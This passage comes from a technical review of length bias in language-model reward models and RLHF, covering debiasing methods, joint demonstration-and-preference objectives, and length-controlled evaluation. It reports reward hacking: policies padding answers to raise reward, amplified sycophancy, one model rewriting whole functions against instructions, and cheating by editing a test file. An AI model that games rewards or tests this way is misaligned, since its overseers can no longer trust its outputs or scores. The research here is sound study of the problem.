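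Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetition and other crude padding are improbable under the starting policy, so the penalty discourages them, and more descriptive answers become a less penalised way to add tokens. Without the penalty, models trained on the formula gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD but won less often, at 53% and 51%. On Stack the win rate barely changed. If they are right, rewarding length can produce some detail as a by-product, as long as something else limits verbosity.

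### Why a slight lean grows

Reward models seem to learn very little from most comparisons. Singhal and colleagues recorded a model's confidence on every training pair over several passes through the data, defining confidence as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For most pairs it stayed near zero. They then grouped the pairs by average confidence and computed how often the longer answer had been chosen in each group. That rate rose almost linearly with confidence. The model usually scored the longer answer higher both in the pairs it got confidently right and in those it got confidently wrong.

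They attribute this to a small set of easy pairs that dominates training. The reason one answer is better than another, such as a correct date or a closer reading of the question, often varies from pair to pair. Length differs in almost every pair and is easy to detect, so even a slight preference for longer answers pushes training in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives theoretical support for the general idea, proving that, under certain conditions, a simplified neural network learns a simple but misleading feature faster than the relevant one early in training.

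Removing the easy pairs did not eliminate the correlation with length, though. When Singhal and colleagues retrained on roughly the lower-confidence half of the data, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. It should have fallen much further if a few easy pairs were the whole cause.

Optimisation then amplifies the preference for length a second time, as in the wine stain example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the corresponding theory for flattery. Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the average log-odds by which raters favour it, and if the reward does, training makes agreement more common. The same reasoning should apply to length.

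### Attempts to stop it in 2023

Singhal and colleagues first tried to hold length down while training the policy. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted points for length, and skipped updates on very long answers. On WebGPT, three of these changes cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, with a small loss of quality. Simulated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training 45% to 49% of the time. But the answers were still longer than the 100 tokens the policy had started with, and the length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack because the reward never rose during training. On RLCD, the stronger KL penalty left answers slightly longer than before.

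Changing the comparison data had larger effects, both good and bad. The most direct method was balancing, which discards pairs until the longer answer is preferred half the time at every size of length gap. On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. Guessing would get 50%, so with length balanced, the model had learned almost nothing about what raters wanted.

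Balancing worked well on Stack, where the reward model kept an accuracy of 61.9% with almost no correlation with length. The policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the simulated judges still preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, which stayed at 0.62. One possible reason is that other features of a good answer, such as relevant detail, also make it longer, so a reward model that learns them will favour long answers even when the data don't favour length overall.

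A less targeted change added pairs in which the losing answer belongs to a different prompt, to make the reward model's scores depend on relevance. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any dataset. But on RLCD, the policy's answers were longer than under ordinary training, and the simulated judges preferred them less often.

Using larger reward models or combining several did not solve the problem either. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the reward models' accuracy only slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models, hoping that each would make different mistakes. This reduced the policy's ability to exploit errors, but all five were trained on the same comparisons and shared some faults. In one example, they all gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question.

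### What newer reward models do

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested amplification more directly by comparing people and reward models on the same pairs of answers. They had GPT-4o write longer and shorter versions of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, with instructions to change only the length. People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular preference dataset, scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time.

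Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn slight biases in their training data into strong preferences, but their own data on length fit this only loosely. They report that length and human choice were related in much the same way in a sample of the training data as in the new judgments, where people mostly picked the shorter version. The sample therefore seems to contain no bias towards length for the models to amplify. The models may instead have responded to something that came with the extra words, such as jargon, which the training data do slightly favour. In the published example, the longer version replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training".

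Since then, developers have curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this worked. They compared a reward model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa, with four newer ones at or near the top of a standard benchmark. Their main test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be right or wrong at any length.

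Fein and colleagues had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, and these verbose versions averaged 477 words. Each reward model scored the incorrect solution against both the concise and the verbose correct solutions. If length made no difference, the correct solution would win equally often in both tests. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, in which the reward models scored 64 answers to each prompt.

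| Reward model | Correct solution wins when concise | Correct solution wins when verbose | Verbose, after correction | Reward-length correlation, everyday instructions | Reward-length correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.134 | 0.022 |
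| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell the correct solution from the incorrect one when they were about equally long, but it picked the correct one 83.7% of the time when it was much longer. The accuracy of the four newer models instead fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues conclude that trying to remove a bias toward length can create a bias against it.

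This is weaker evidence that reward models favour short answers than it may seem. "Concise" here means an ordinary worked solution of 171 words, and the test never compared the concise correct solution with the verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions but report no second check after the rewriting, so the 300 extra words may contain mistakes that deserve a lower score. Most readers would also prefer not to read a 477-word solution to a school maths problem. A penalty for verbosity is a fault when it ranks a wrong answer above a right one, which happened in 44% of cases with AllenAI-Llama-8B.

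Fein and colleagues also tested a correction. They found the direction in each model's internal representation that separates verbose solutions from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose by 8 to 19 points for three of the newer models, but by only 2 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which could be chance. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than a point in all four. The DeBERTa model's accuracy dropped from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that its apparent skill had come from length. Researchers have published many other corrections since 2023. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, changes how much each training pair counts.

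Across a wider range of prompts, the newer models still tend to score longer answers higher. On RewardBench 2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. But these figures pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect which prompts call for long answers. The within-prompt correlations in the table, which are closer to what Singhal and colleagues measured, are much smaller. For the newer models, they range from −0.06 to 0.13 on everyday instructions and stay within 0.03 of zero on GSM8K.

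Comparing these figures with the 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023 exaggerates the improvement. The DeBERTa model is also from 2023, yet its correlation on everyday instructions is only 0.17, so differences in the prompts and answers probably account for much of the gap. Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation on the same answers is only slightly lower, at 0.13. The decline is much clearer on GSM8K, where the DeBERTa model's correlation is 0.30 and those of all the newer models are close to zero.

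Size may explain part of the decline. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B were trained the same way, and on RewardBench 2 the larger model's correlation is 0.30, compared with 0.47 for the smaller. Similarly, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that an AI judge with 8 billion parameters was more easily swayed by copied and pasted text than one with 70 billion. Singhal and colleagues gained little from using a larger model, but it was less than twice the size of the smaller one.

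The reward for length has therefore weakened by an uncertain amount, and it has reversed for heavily padded maths solutions. On everyday instructions, three of the four newer models still score longer answers slightly higher, and a policy trained with a weak KL penalty could learn to write longer answers as a result.

Penalising length more heavily can make a policy more overconfident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small policy with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted points for every token. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change in the runs without a penalty. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, which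 the penalty discourages, and because the reward model already scored hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it contained no expression of doubt.

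## What happens to length when one reward model learns from both sources?

When demonstrations are short and raters pick long answers, a joint reward model learns a length coefficient between those it would learn from each source alone. It can favour long answers, short answers or neither, depending mainly on the weight given to demonstrations. In experiments, training on demonstrations holds length down, though sometimes unstably. Most of these experiments use synthetic demonstrations or AI judges, so they are a better test of the mechanism than of a conflict between human writers and human raters.

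### The joint objective and its gradients

Li and colleagues call their joint method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, or AIHF. It looks for the reward r that maximises

w · E[log π_r(y | x)] + E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

The first average is over demonstrations and the second is over comparisons, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The policy π_r is optimal for the reward r under the usual KL penalty. A reward fits well if its optimal policy would probably have written the demonstrations and if it ranks answers as the raters did. The demonstration weight w sets how much the first requirement counts relative to the second. With w = 0, the method reduces to ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

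Training moves the reward's parameters in the direction that increases this sum, which is the gradient, written ∇. For one comparison, the gradient is

(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)), where Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Each training update on a preference pair raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is large when the reward model ranked the pair wrongly and small when it already ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin.

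The demonstration gradient takes another step, because the reward affects the probability of a demonstration only through the policy. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for the best policy gives

log π_r(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The first term on the right does not depend on the reward. The last one does, since Z(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible answers. Differentiating log Z(x) gives the average of ∇r/β over the policy's own answers, so the full gradient is

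(1/β) · (average of ∇r over demonstrations − average of ∇r over the policy's answers)

Training raises the reward on the demonstrations and lowers it on the policy's current outputs. Li and colleagues omit the factor 1/β from their statement of this result but include it in their proof. The factor matters because a weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) gives the demonstrations more weight.

Suppose one term of the reward is θ times the answer's length, so the term's derivative with respect to θ is the length. The demonstration gradient for θ is the average length of the demonstrations minus that of the policy's answers, all divided by β. This is the matching rule from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The gradient lowers θ once the policy's answers are longer on average than the demonstrations. The comparison gradient raises θ whenever longer answers win more often than the reward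 model predicts.

Li and colleagues assume "for ease of exposition" that the two answers in a pair have the same length. The comparisons then carry no information about θ, and the conflict disappears. The method doesn't need this assumption, and real pairs rarely satisfy it.

Solving for the best policy after every change to the reward would take too much computation. AIHF instead alternates between improving the policy a little under the current reward and updating the reward using a sampled demonstration, policy answer and comparison.

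### A worked example

This is a constructed example with round numbers. The reward is r = θ × length, with length in hundreds of tokens, and β = 1. The reference policy's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 100. (This allows a few negative lengths, which don't matter here.) Demonstrations for the same prompts average 150 tokens. The two answers in each comparison differ by 100 tokens, and raters choose the longer one 60% of the time.

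Multiplying this normal distribution by exp(θ × length) moves its mean by θ and leaves its spread unchanged. The policy's mean length is therefore 2 + θ, and the demonstration gradient is 1.5 − 2.0 − θ. The reward model predicts that the longer answer will win with probability σ(θ), which makes the comparison gradient 0.6 − σ(θ). The joint reward model settles where the two cancel:

w(1.5 − 2.0 − θ) + 0.6 − σ(θ) = 0

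| Training data | Length coefficient θ | Policy's mean length in tokens | Predicted longer-wins rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | −0.50 | 150 | 38% |
| Both, w = 1 | −0.32 | 168 | 42% |
| Both, w = 0.2 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| Both, w = 0.1 | 0.14 | 214 | 54% |
| Comparisons alone | 0.41 | 241 | 60% |

At w = 1, training starts from θ = 0 with a gradient of −0.5 from the demonstrations and +0.1 from the comparisons, so θ falls. As it falls, the policy's answers get closer to the demonstrations in length, which weakens the demonstration gradient. The reward model's predictions also move further from the raters' choices, which strengthens the comparison gradient. The two gradients balance at −0.18 and +0.18.

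The result matches neither source. The policy's answers are 168 tokens long, compared with 150 for the demonstrations, and the reward model predicts that the longer answer will lose most comparisons, although raters preferred it in 60% of them. Reducing w to 0.1 brings the predictions closer to the raters' choices but makes the policy's answers 64 tokens longer than the demonstrations.

The sign of θ flips at w = 0.2. At that weight the reward does not depend on length, so a developer who checked only the correlation between reward and length would find no bias. Both sources still contain a clear signal about length, but the two signals cancel. They would not cancel at the same weight on prompts where the gap between writers and raters was larger or smaller.

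A more flexible reward for length would not fit both sources. If demonstration lengths have the same spread as the reference policy's, the reward that reproduces them is a straight line that slopes down, while the reward that fits the comparisons slopes up. The model would need a separate length term for each source.

The outcome also depends on the reference policy. If developers have already fine-tuned it on the demonstrations, so that it averages 150 tokens, the demonstration gradient starts at zero and counteracts lengthening only once the answers get longer. With w = 1, θ settles at 0.08 and the policy averages 158 tokens. The reward now slightly favours long answers, but only a fifth as much as it would with the comparisons alone.

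By contrast, with the original reference policy and w = 1, synthetic demonstrations averaging 350 tokens would raise θ to 1.31. The policy would average 331 tokens, and the reward model would predict that the longer answer wins 79% of comparisons, a much stronger preference for length than the raters showed.

### Adding the two rewards or averaging the sources

The usual sequence of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning combines the sources differently. In the example, fine-tuning first shortens the reference policy's average response from 200 to 150 tokens. Optimising the reward learned from the comparisons then adds 41 tokens, for a final average of about 190.

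Li and colleagues show that this is a general pattern. When the list of possible answers is fixed, the usual sequence gives the policy that is best for the sum of two rewards, one implied by the demonstrations and one by the comparisons. Here the sum is about −0.09 (−0.50 + 0.41), which reduces the length from 200 tokens to roughly 190. AIHF instead gives a weighted average of the policies that each source would produce alone, with weights that depend on how much data each source supplies.

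They argue that averaging is more reliable. In one of their examples, two answers are equally good. Demonstrators wrote each answer 50 times, but raters happened to choose the first in 6 out of 10 comparisons. The usual sequence relies on this small sample of comparisons, so its policy gives the first answer 60% of the time. AIHF pools the counts and gets 56 out of 110, or 51%, much closer to the true 50%.

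This argument assumes that both sources are noisy measurements of the same preference. If writers stop early to save effort while raters actually want longer responses, pooling the data produces a compromise between the two lengths that depends on how much of each kind of data the developer bought, rather than removing an error.

In the wine stain example, 80 of 100 writers give the short answer and raters pick the long one in 73 of 100 comparisons, so AIHF writes the long answer (20 + 73)/200, or 46.5%, of the time. If the developer collects 1,000 comparisons instead, and raters still pick the long answer 73% of the time, AIHF's share rises to 68%. The joint policy goes from mostly short answers to mostly long ones, even though nobody's preferences changed. The usual sequence gives 40% in both cases. A fixed weight w avoids this dependence on dataset size, but someone has to choose w.

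The joint method does have an advantage when the KL penalty is weak. In the length example, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 would take the policy to 605 tokens with comparisons alone and 555 with fine-tuning first. AIHF with w = 1 would keep it at 151, because the demonstration gradient depends on the lengths the policy writes and grows as those lengths drift. The usual sequence uses the demonstrations only once, before the drift begins.

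### When every token earns its own reward

So far the reward has been a single score for a whole answer. In their general formulation, Li and colleagues instead give each token a reward and add these up, discounting later tokens. Summing creates a second length effect, which doesn't depend on what writers or raters prefer.

Suppose each token adds 0.01 points on average to an answer's score. A 40-token answer then scores 0.4 and a 150-token answer 1.5, and the reward model predicts that the longer one will win 75% of the time. If each token instead subtracts 0.01 points, the longer answer wins only 25% of the time. Adding a constant to every token's reward changes the gap between two answers by that constant times their difference in length, whereas adding a constant to every whole-answer score leaves the gap unchanged. The per-token constant cancels out only if the answers are equally long,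 as Li and colleagues assume. They also use a common simplification that treats the whole answer as one action, which avoids the problem.

Researchers had already seen this effect in adversarial imitation learning, which trains agents such as robots from demonstrations. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's, and the discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour.

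Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. Even when the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert and outputs D = 0.5 everywhere, the first formula gives +0.69 per step and the second gives −0.69. As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains, positive rewards encourage the agent to move in loops or take tiny steps to keep collecting them, which is called survival bias. Negative rewards encourage it to finish as soon as possible, which hurts in tasks where the aim is to keep going.

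*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both problems in simple navigation tasks. Agents given positive rewards failed in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In a task that could end in several ways, agents given negative rewards ended their episodes sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be either positive or negative.

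A language model can end its episode at any point by producing the end marker, even before the answer is complete. By analogy, a reward that is always positive for each token would encourage the model to keep writing, and one that is always negative would encourage it to stop.

The same sum appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β · log(π/π_ref), which is a sum over the answer's tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives a strong correlation between this reward and length.

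Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested the effect of the summing. They took two sets of 27,000 comparisons from the same dataset. The chosen answer was always the longer one in the first set and always the shorter one in the second. A 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks rose to 51.0% after DPO on the first set but fell to 40.6% after DPO on the second. They then changed only the sum, by sampling the same number of tokens from both answers in each pair. Training on the second set then gave 49.7%, so the drop came largely from the summing rather than the comparisons.

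But summing doesn't always make answers longer. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that also sums over tokens, yet in every setting this method's answers were among the three shortest of the methods compared. Summing gives longer answers higher scores only if the average extra token adds to the score, and this can differ between methods and datasets.

### What a reward learns from demonstrations

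The demonstration gradient raises the reward on one set of texts and lowers it on another, much as a discriminator does. It doesn't separate differences in quality from other differences. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, warn that a discriminator trained on demonstrations and a model's own answers may therefore learn to detect who wrote an answer. A person or a stronger model will use different verbs and formats from the model in training, and these differences can be easier to detect than helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar don't mention length, but it is at least as easy to detect as verbs and formats.

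They propose replacing the demonstrations with answers from a copy of the model fine-tuned on those demonstrations. The discriminator then compares the copy's answers with the original model's, so both sets come from closely related sources. In their tests on helpful and harmless replies, with demonstrations from GPT-4, this reward model picked better answers than reward models trained directly on the demonstrations. They also compared its picks with those of a reward model trained on human preferences, using GPT-4 as judge. Its picks won 42% of comparisons and lost 23% on the harmless replies, and won 32% and lost 38% on the helpful ones. The rest were ties.

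This remedy probably reduces differences in length less than differences in wording. Fine-tuning teaches the copy to stop where the demonstrators did, so if their answers were shorter than the original model's, the copy's will be too. The discriminator could still tell the two sets apart by length.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that makes length an explicit input to the reward. PARED describes each answer with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the number of tokens. A simple discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate the probability that an answer is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. PARED gives one score to the whole answer, so the sign of the logarithm causes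 no survival bias.

The demonstrations are synthetic, despite the paper's title. GPT-5.1 generated 4,000 of them, half for adults and half for children, with an average length of 532 tokens. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on these answers, then trained it with the learned reward. They fitted the discriminator once and froze it in one run, and kept refitting it on the policy's recent answers in the other.

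| Discriminator | Mean length, first 50 steps | Mean length, last 50 steps | Win rate against the original model | Win rate when the reward excludes length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 | 1,480 | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 553 | 648 | 85.8% | 84.6% |

With the frozen discriminator, answers grew to almost three times the length of the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator scored the policy's answer as more like a demonstration than the real one in about 92% of pairs. The formula gave a positive weight to length and to length squared, so the reward kept rising far beyond the lengths in the data. The policy raised its score by writing longer answers, without becoming better than GPT-5.1.

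This positive weight may have come from very little evidence. After the model was fine-tuned, a discriminator could rank demonstrations above the model's answers only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The discriminator had almost no differences to learn from, and optimisation with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) could turn a slight and possibly accidental preference for length into a very large effect. The frozen discriminator caused no comparable growth in length when training started from the original model, whose answers were much easier to tell from the demonstrations.

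Refitting suppressed the shortcut, as the demonstration gradient predicts, but only partly. Once the policy's answers became too long, extra length was evidence that an answer came from the policy, so the reward for length weakened. The final answers were still about 22% longer than the demonstrations, and their length distribution was further from the demonstrations' than when this stage of training began. A judge model nevertheless preferred them to the frozen run's answers in 84% of direct comparisons, excluding ties.

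Leaving length out of the reward worked about as well as refitting. Without the length feature, the frozen and refitted versions had almost the same win rate. This suggests the demonstrations' length added little useful information in this setting, though length may also affect the judge's decisions.

PARED uses no comparisons, so it tests only the demonstration half of the joint objective. The demonstrations came from a model that writes at length, so the experiment can't show how a reward model would treat short answers written by people. It does show that a reward learned from demonstrations can favour long answers, and that the restraining effect of demonstrations depends on updating the reward as the policy changes.

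### Training on both sources at once

Li and colleagues combined both sources but do not report answer lengths. Their data also contained little of the conflict over length between demonstration writers and raters. None of the demonstrations for their language models were answers that people had written as examples. The smaller models' demonstrations were 10,000 chosen answers from the same preference dataset that supplied the comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model's demonstrations came from UltraChat, whose synthetic answers are long, and the training cut off every sequence at 512 tokens.

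They also tried a simpler variant that adds a fine-tuning loss to DPO:

w · (log-probability of the demonstrations) + (the DPO objective on the comparisons)

The average score on six benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.5% to 64.3%, as the weight fell from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001. Most of those benchmarks require a short or fixed answer, so a change in the length of the model's ordinary replies would hardly affect their scores.

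Lu and colleagues do report lengths for the same kind of combination, but their fine-tuning loss uses the chosen answer from each comparison instead of a separate demonstration. GPT-4 judged all the win rates. The first two rows show win rates against the benchmark's reference model, and the last two show win rates against the fine-tuned starting model.

| Model and data | Mean length in tokens, DPO | Mean length, DPO with fine-tuning loss | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, DPO with fine-tuning loss |
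|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 372 | 308 | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 422 | 380 | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF dialogues | 250 | 41 | 74.5% | 86.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR summaries | 54 | 41 | 61.0% | 45.7% |

The added loss shortened answers in all four cases, even though the demonstrations here were the chosen answers from preference data, which tend to be longer than the rejected ones. The gradient of this loss compares the demonstrations with what the policy currently writes, not with the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis by Park and colleagues in which DPO-trained models wrote answers almost twice as long as those in their training data. Even the chosen answers are short by comparison, so training on them makes the policy's answers shorter.

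The effect on quality was mixed. Win rates fell in three of the four cases, most sharply on summaries, where the shorter versions may have left out important content. On HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the win rate rose by almost 12 points while the average reply shrank from 250 tokens to 41. Chosen replies in that dataset can be very brief, such as "I'll give you the links." But GPT-4 may have overrated short replies there. Another method averaged 15 tokens per reply and won 79% of the time, although Lu and colleagues found that many of its replies omitted necessary content.

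### Human demonstrations with a judge's preferences

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying the conflict between human writers and preference judgments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories, using 25,000 Reddit prompts and the well-rated stories people had posted in reply. An AI judge compared each generated story with the human one, and a discriminator estimated the probability that the generated story was written by a human. The model's reward was this probability if its story won the comparison and zero if it lost.

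When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied heavily on length. The model's stories then alternated between getting longer and shorter during training, and the judge's reward was lower than with a discriminator that could not use length so easily.

The worked example suggests how such swings can arise. Suppose each update changes θ by a step size times the left-hand side of the equation, and the policy then adapts fully to the new reward. With w = 1 and β = 1, a step size above about 0.8 overshoots the balance point, so the reward alternates between favouring answers that are too long and answers that are too short. Above about 1.6, it never settles. With β = 0.1, overshooting begins at a step size of 0.01, because answer length is now much more sensitive to changes in the reward. Li and colleagues prove that AIHF converges, but their proof requires the step size to shrink as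 the number of training steps grows.

Damani and colleagues avoided the swings by giving the discriminator another language model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text. Training became more stable, and the share of comparisons won against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.

Stories from the model trained only on the judge's preferences won slightly more often, but GPT-5.5 rated about 30% of them overly descriptive or overwritten, compared with almost none when training included the discriminator. Overwritten stories aren't necessarily long, but the result suggests that human demonstrations can restrain verbosity even when the reward model has no direct measure of length. It also suggests that the judge's preferences alone encouraged a style that people seldom use.

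A second experiment tested the size of edits, which is closer to length. The model had to fix bugs in Python programs, and the demonstrations were 22,000 human-written fixes, most of which changed very little. When it was trained only on whether the program passed its tests, the model rewrote whole functions, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. With a discriminator trained on the human fixes, its edits were about as small as people's, and the share of programs it fixed still rose from 50% to 65%. However, the tests didn't reward larger edits, so the discriminator didn't have to counteract the rest of the reward. It might have to do so with preference raters, who may favour longer text.

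Damani and colleagues multiply their two rewards, while AIHF adds its two objectives. A large enough gain in one part of a sum can make up for a loss in the other, but a discriminator score near zero brings the whole product near zero, however well the answer does otherwise. The product also has no weight w to choose. Damani and colleagues compared adding and multiplying the rewards on a number puzzle where the model could cheat by editing the test file. The sum still rewarded cheating after the discriminator had learned to detect it, and the product did not. On the bug fixes, where slightly larger edits looked only slightly less human, the two methods worked about equally well. Length is probably more like edit size than like cheating, since an answer that runs 20 tokens over is only a little less typical of its demonstrators. Multiplying the rewards may therefore protect against excess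 length little better than adding them with a well-chosen weight.

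## What is left of raters' preferences when length is held equal?

When researchers hold length equal, raters usually still prefer the same side, but by a smaller margin. Whether the smaller margin is a better measure of quality depends on why raters chose the longer answers, which their votes alone can't show.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. The models trained on raters' choices still learned to write longer summaries than the posters had, because raters preferred longer ones. Raters chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary over the poster's about 70% of the time.

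To find out how much of this preference came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons. It predicts the winner from which policy wrote each summary and from the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols,

P(A beats B) = σ(a_A − a_B + θ · ln(L_A/L_B))

where L is a summary's length and a is the strength of the policy that wrote it. The human writers count as one more policy. This is the Bradley-Terry model with one score per policy instead of one per answer, plus a length coefficient θ, which here applies to the logarithm of length. Setting the length ratio to 1 makes the last term zero and gives the length-controlled comparison.

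Controlling for length lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries by about 5 points, to around 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. When raters scored separate qualities, the lead was particularly large for coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary kept. Covering more information takes more words, so some of the effect attributed to length in the regression may have been a preference for detail.

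### A worked example

Suppose a regression on comparisons between two models gives

P(A wins) = σ(0.3 + 0.6 · ln(L_A/L_B))

When A's answer is 1.5 times as long as B's, the logarithm of the length ratio is 0.41 and A wins 63% of the time. At equal length, the second term is zero and A wins 57% of the time. A would win half the time if its answers were 61% as long as B's.

The regression can separate strength from length only because the length ratio varies from pair to pair. If A's answers were always 1.5 times as long, the data would give only a 63% win rate. A strength of 0.3 with a θ of 0.6 would fit that rate. So would a strength of 0.54 with a θ of 0, which implies that A also wins 63% of the time at equal length, or a strength of 0 with a θ of 1.34, which implies that the models are equally good.

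### When the lengths barely overlap

Stiennon and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tested their Reddit models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, and the two sets overlapped little in length. So the researchers had raters score each summary from 1 to 7, then used linear regression to estimate how much the score rose with length for each source.

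| Source of the summary | Mean length in characters | Mean score | Points gained per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, Reddit demonstrations only | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.3B model, Reddit human feedback | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| 6.7B model, Reddit human feedback | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B model, news demonstrations | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
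| T5, an older model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

Longer summaries tended to score higher for every source, and the association was strongest for the two models trained on human feedback, whose summaries were short. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that these models would do better if they wrote more. Extending the 6.7-billion-parameter model's trend line to 300 characters gives a score of 6.34, higher than any in the table. But the lengths of its summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 300 is far outside the range it wrote, and the gain per character would probably shrink well before that length.

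The article's first three sentences scored 0.69 points higher than the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that at 314 characters, the references' own length, the opening sentences would have scored 5.68, leaving a gap of 0.14. If the references were instead lengthened to 475 characters, and gained points at their own rate of 0.14 per 100 characters, they would score about 5.77 and the gap would be 0.46. Length therefore explains four-fifths of the difference or one-third of it, depending on which side's length is adjusted. A regression with a single length coefficient gives only one answer because it assumes that added length raises both sides' scores at the same rate.

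The raters also had good reasons for disliking some of the references. Stiennon and colleagues read 20 cases, out of 143, in which the opening sentences had won by at least three points. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers would see the headline, and in 10 it included information not in the article.

### Correcting an AI judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adapted the regression to it. With the symbols used above, their formula is

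P(model beats baseline) = σ(a + θ · tanh(Δ/s) + c · d)

Here a is the model's strength relative to the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, where d is how hard the instruction is for the baseline and c is how much that difficulty matters for this model. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a length difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and further length adds almost nothing. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term and averages the prediction over all instructions.

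Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be "as concise as possible" while keeping all necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against the baseline's standard answers.

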